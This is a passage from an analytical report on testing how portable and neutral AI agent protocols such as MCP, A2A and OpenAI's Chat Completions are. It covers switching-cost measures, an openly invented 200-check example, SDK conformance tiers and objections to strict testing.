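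| Time to a shared version | Months from a feature's launch in one product to a stable shared specification | Most features within 12 months |
| Work needed to leave | Time to move an agent to a rival, divided by the time to upgrade it with the same provider | 1.5 or less |

Testers could run the last test with the invoicing company's agent and its 300 test cases. One team upgrades the agent to its current provider's newest model, while another moves it to a rival's model. Each team stops when the agent scores within two points of its old result. If, for illustration, the upgrade took 10 days and the move took 25, the ratio of move time to upgrade time would be 2.5, well above the pass mark.

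Dividing by the upgrade time accounts for work that the customer would have had to do anyway. Testers should also time the move in both directions. If leaving Claude for GPT takes 25 days and leaving GPT for Claude takes 24, the two are about equally hard to leave. If leaving GPT takes only 12, Claude is harder to leave. Testing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google this way requires timing six moves.

The time test should cover only features that need work from server authors, because a rival can copy the others without anyone's agreement. The testers should take these features from the providers' published change logs, because a list made from memory would contain mostly the famous disputes.

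### An example with 200 checks

One experiment can test both whether features work in every host and whether the standard's originator has a lead. Testers could choose 10 MCP servers at random from those in a public registry that have the same five features: a tool, a resource, a prompt template, a question to the user and an interactive page. They would then try all five features of each server in four hosts, for a total of 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 checks.

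Models don't behave the same way every time, so the testers repeat each check five times and count it as a pass if at least four attempts work. They also name the tool in each request, so that a model's poor choice of tool doesn't count as a fault in the host. At two minutes an attempt, the experiment takes about 33 hours. The results here are invented.

| Host | Checks passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
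| Originator's host | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| Rival A | 36 of 50 | 72% |
| Rival B | 33 of 50 | 66% |
| Rival C | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| All four | 147 of 200 | 73.5% |

Overall portability is 73.5%. The rivals pass 99 of their 150 checks, an average of 66%, so the originator leads by 30 percentage points.

The 73.5% average doesn't show how many features work on all four hosts. That count can't exceed 30 of the 50, because Rival C passes only 30. It could be zero, because the four hosts have 53 failures between them (2 + 14 + 17 + 20), enough for every feature to fail somewhere. A server author who wants to write one version for all four hosts needs this count more than the average, so the testers should report both.

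The 30-point lead fails the suggested test, but it doesn't prove that the originator steered anyone towards its own product. Several ordinary causes could produce the same number:

- The originator built its host alongside the protocol and had a head start. If so, the lead should shrink when the testers repeat the experiment a year later.
- Rivals may have left functions out on purpose. Rival C's 20 failures could come from just two decisions, because a host that lacks resources and prompt templates fails on both for all 10 servers.
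- Server authors may test mostly in the most popular host. If the most popular host belonged to a company that hadn't started the protocol, and it led too, popularity would be the likelier cause.

Evidence of steering would have to link the lead to something the originator did. For example, the failures might cluster in functions whose format came from the originator's own API, or the lead might grow each time the originator released a feature before sharing its specification. A small lead wouldn't clear the originator either, because the 200 checks leave out everything it offers outside the protocol.

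### How MCP grades its SDKs

MCP already has part of what the conformance test requires. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* defines three tiers for grading the project's official SDKs. A Tier 1 SDK must pass every applicable test in the official suite, support a new version of the specification before its release, and fix critical bugs within seven days. A Tier 2 SDK must pass 80% of the tests, support a new version within six months, and fix critical bugs within two weeks. Tier 3 has no minimum.

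Each SDK's maintainers run the tests on their own code and publish the results. They submit evidence to a working group, which decides whether the SDK moves up a tier. An SDK can lose Tier 1 status if any test on its latest stable release fails continuously for four weeks.

In August 2026, Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* listed the TypeScript, Python, C#, Go and Rust SDKs in Tier 1, Java and Ruby in Tier 2, and Swift, PHP and Kotlin in Tier 3. An SDK's tier can change quickly. The Ruby SDK, which began at Shopify, passed 83.3% of the server tests in March and all of them by its first stable release in July, according to Model Context Protocol's *The Official Ruby SDK for MCP Reaches 1.0* (2026). It has since reached Tier 1, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

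Averages can mislead here too. In an August audit, the PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. The combined pass rate is 66%, even though the server rate is 100% and the client rate is 20%. Thirty-eight of the 40 client failures involved authorization, the steps by which a client gets permission to use a protected server. The invoicing company would have little to worry about if it used this SDK to build its server, but a company that used it to build a client might be unable to sign in to that server.

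The Model Context Protocol (MCP) test suite used to lag behind the specification, so SDK maintainers worked from the English text. When tests came later, they sometimes revealed that two supposedly compliant SDKs disagreed. A newer rule, SEP-2484, requires a test before a proposal that changes the protocol's observable behaviour can become final. The proposal also needs a file that matches each MUST and SHOULD to a check or gives a reason for leaving it out. A proposal with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions would stand out, and its sponsor would have to ask why.

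The tests still miss much of what matters for portability:

- They don't have to cover anything marked MAY, and no tier requires extensions such as MCP Apps.
- Proposals that became final before the rule took effect don't need new tests.
- The rule exempts behaviour that the other side can't observe, including how a client displays things. Much of the difference between hosts is of this kind, such as how much of a long result the model sees.
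- The tiers apply to SDKs. A host's maker can run the suite on its product, but nobody requires it to.

Some developers outside the official projects have run the suite voluntarily. *Conformance evidence*, a file that accompanies an independent server project, records runs from August 2026 against both the 2025 and 2026 versions of MCP and describes them as evidence, not certification. A host's maker could publish the same kind of record.

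### MCP's results

In this table, "partly met" means that MCP passes for some functions or features but not others, "not met" means that documented facts rule out a pass, and "unmeasured" means that no known measurement is good enough to decide.

| Test | Result for MCP | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent implementations | Partly met | Home-made clients work with tools, but nobody has tested every function without a shared SDK |
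| Conformance suite | Partly met | Tests cover optional functions such as requests for user input, but not every rule or extension |
| Features in every host | Not met | Prompt templates don't work in VS Code's current Copilot sessions |
| Originator's lead | Unmeasured | Lists record which functions hosts support, not whether servers work in them |
| Official examples | Not met | The server quickstart covers only Claude Desktop |
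| Time to a shared version | Partly met | Interactive pages took under four months; sample calls have no shared version after a year |
| Work needed to leave | Unmeasured | Nobody has published a timed move |

MCP would probably meet the IETF's looser rule on independent implementations. The TypeScript and Python SDKs have separate code and are very widely used, and products built with one regularly connect to products built with the other. Under the stricter test, neither product could use a shared SDK. Nearly a fifth of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied have their own client code, so the products needed for this test already exist.

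The published client lists give a rough idea of Anthropic's lead as the standard's originator. Leaving out VS Code, whose support is partial, they cover eight hosts and four core functions: tools, resources, prompts and requests for user input. Anthropic's two products have 7 of 8 possible entries (88%), and the six products from other companies have 16 of 24 (67%), a gap of about 21 points. But goose and Cursor have all four functions, more than Claude.ai has. ChatGPT's single entry dates from May, before OpenAI expanded its support, and hosts may support functions that the lists omit. Tools are the only function listed for all eight hosts.

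ChatGPT's file functions are the borderline case on timing, with a delay of about nine months if the maintainers finish the shared extension by the end of the year. Tool search doesn't count, because a host can provide it alone. But *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) set new priorities for the Model Context Protocol, and the project's blog describes one, progressive discovery, that would involve server authors. It would let a server with a hundred tools offer a small starting point and reveal more as the conversation narrows. Work on it was only starting nine months after Anthropic released tool search.

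Official support for new versions has a better record. On 29 June 2026, a month before the July specification came out, developers could already try it in test releases of all four SDKs then in Tier 1, according to the Model Context Protocol project. GitHub (2026), a Microsoft company, had its own MCP server ready five days before the release. Anthropic announced on release day that support was "being rolled out" across Claude products. For this revision, early access to the specification wasn't limited to Anthropic, which created the protocol.

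### A2A and Chat Completions

Google's A2A protocol meets the criterion that no one party should dominate better than MCP does, because its first rules gave Google only one of the eight seats on the steering committee. It has not been measured on any of the seven tests of use. A fair assessment would start with the same experiment, using agents from several companies in place of servers and hosts. It would also have to check whether Google's agent products pass more of the tests than those of the other seven companies on the committee.

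OpenAI's Chat Completions format has almost nothing to show on process, since OpenAI alone decides how it works. Its results on use are mixed:

- Partly met: independent implementations and the work needed to leave. Many companies have written their own versions, but only programs with simple requests move easily between them.
- Not met: the conformance suite, features in every product and time to a shared version. Willison found neither a neutral specification nor a set of compliance tests in December 2025, and Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores or rejects several standard settings. Open Responses is a shared version of a different OpenAI interface.
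- Unmeasured: the originator's lead and the official examples.

OpenAI's lead on Chat Completions would be awkward to measure because its own behaviour is the only reference. OpenAI would pass every check by definition, even where its documentation and software disagreed. One of the more useful effects of a written specification is that the originator can fail the checks too.

### Whether strict tests would freeze a young protocol

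MCP has changed a lot in two years, and its maintainers have removed features that turned out badly. If every change first had to pass seven tests, the maintainers might make fewer changes, and an early mistake could become permanent.

The IETF's experience only partly supports this worry. Housley and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of specifications stayed at the lowest grade, Proposed Standard, and that very few had advanced in the previous decade. But the internet kept changing, because companies could use a Proposed Standard without waiting for the higher grade. Salz and Bradner describe Proposed Standards as good enough to deploy, although they usually don't need any implementation first. The strict rule for advancing was mostly ignored rather than freezing development, and the IETF responded by simplifying it. The IETF also dropped a compulsory annual review that had never taken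 place and nobody seemed to miss.

Portability tests should require few resources and should not block releases. MCP's maintainers could publish a new version on schedule and report its scores afterwards. Buyers could then decide how much a low score matters to them.

SEP-2484 similarly requires tests only after the core maintainers have accepted a proposal, so nobody has to write tests for one that is rejected. The working group also grades SDKs against a fixed version of the test suite, so a new test can't immediately lower an SDK's grade. In the release cycle the maintainers announced in November 2026, a proposal that isn't ready moves to a later version, and a late SDK doesn't delay the specification.

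Tests can also make a standard easier to change. The rule that Tier 1 SDKs must pass every test didn't prevent the protocol's largest revision, in July 2026. GitHub's engineers report that the official tests help coding agents check their own work, which makes it faster to update both the SDKs and products that have separate protocol code. One release is weak evidence, though, and GitHub gives no figures for the time saved.

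The objection is stronger for features that are still taking shape. The group working on MCP's file extension deliberately has no reference implementation yet, because its members expect the design to change once they try it with real storage services. Writing a full set of tests now would make them reluctant to change a first draft. It would be better to require tests only once an extension is stable. Writing tests also takes time, which a large company can spare more easily than a small one. SEP-2484 makes the sponsor responsible for getting a test written, so the invoicing company wouldn't have to do all the work, but sponsors may be slower to accept its proposal.

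### Whether portability would hold everyone to the weakest host

In the example with 200 checks, if every server offered only the features that work in all four hosts, at most 30 of the 50 features would be left. People who use the originator's host would lose at least 18 of the 48 features that work for them now, and users of the other hosts would gain nothing. Customers would have good reason not to want this kind of portability.

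Testing whether a server's features work in every host could encourage companies to delete features, because doing so can raise the score. Testers can prevent this by choosing the servers and features before the test and counting a deleted feature as a failure.

Tests can also record whether a usable substitute exists when a feature doesn't fully work. MCP's extensions already encourage servers to offer one. If a host can't display the invoicing server's interactive table, a plain list of unpaid bills still lets the customer finish the job.

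Suppose 31 of the rivals' 51 failures have a working substitute. The rivals' customers can then finish the task in 130 of 150 checks, or 87%. If the originator's score stays at 48 of 50, its lead falls from 30 points to about 9. Each rival still passes the same number of checks in full, and the originator's users lose no features.

Substitutes have to meet minimum requirements, or companies will count anything as one. A plain-text list of 2,000 invoices isn't a substitute for a table that a user can sort. The testers could require that a customer be able to complete the same task with the substitute in, say, no more than twice the time. They should also publish the share of functions that pass fully alongside the share that pass with substitutes, because a host that relies on substitutes for most functions is a much worse choice for a customer considering a move.

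Testers can leave out functions that don't apply to a product if they give a reason for each, as SEP-2484 requires for rules without a test. A company that claims many exclusions would have to defend them publicly.
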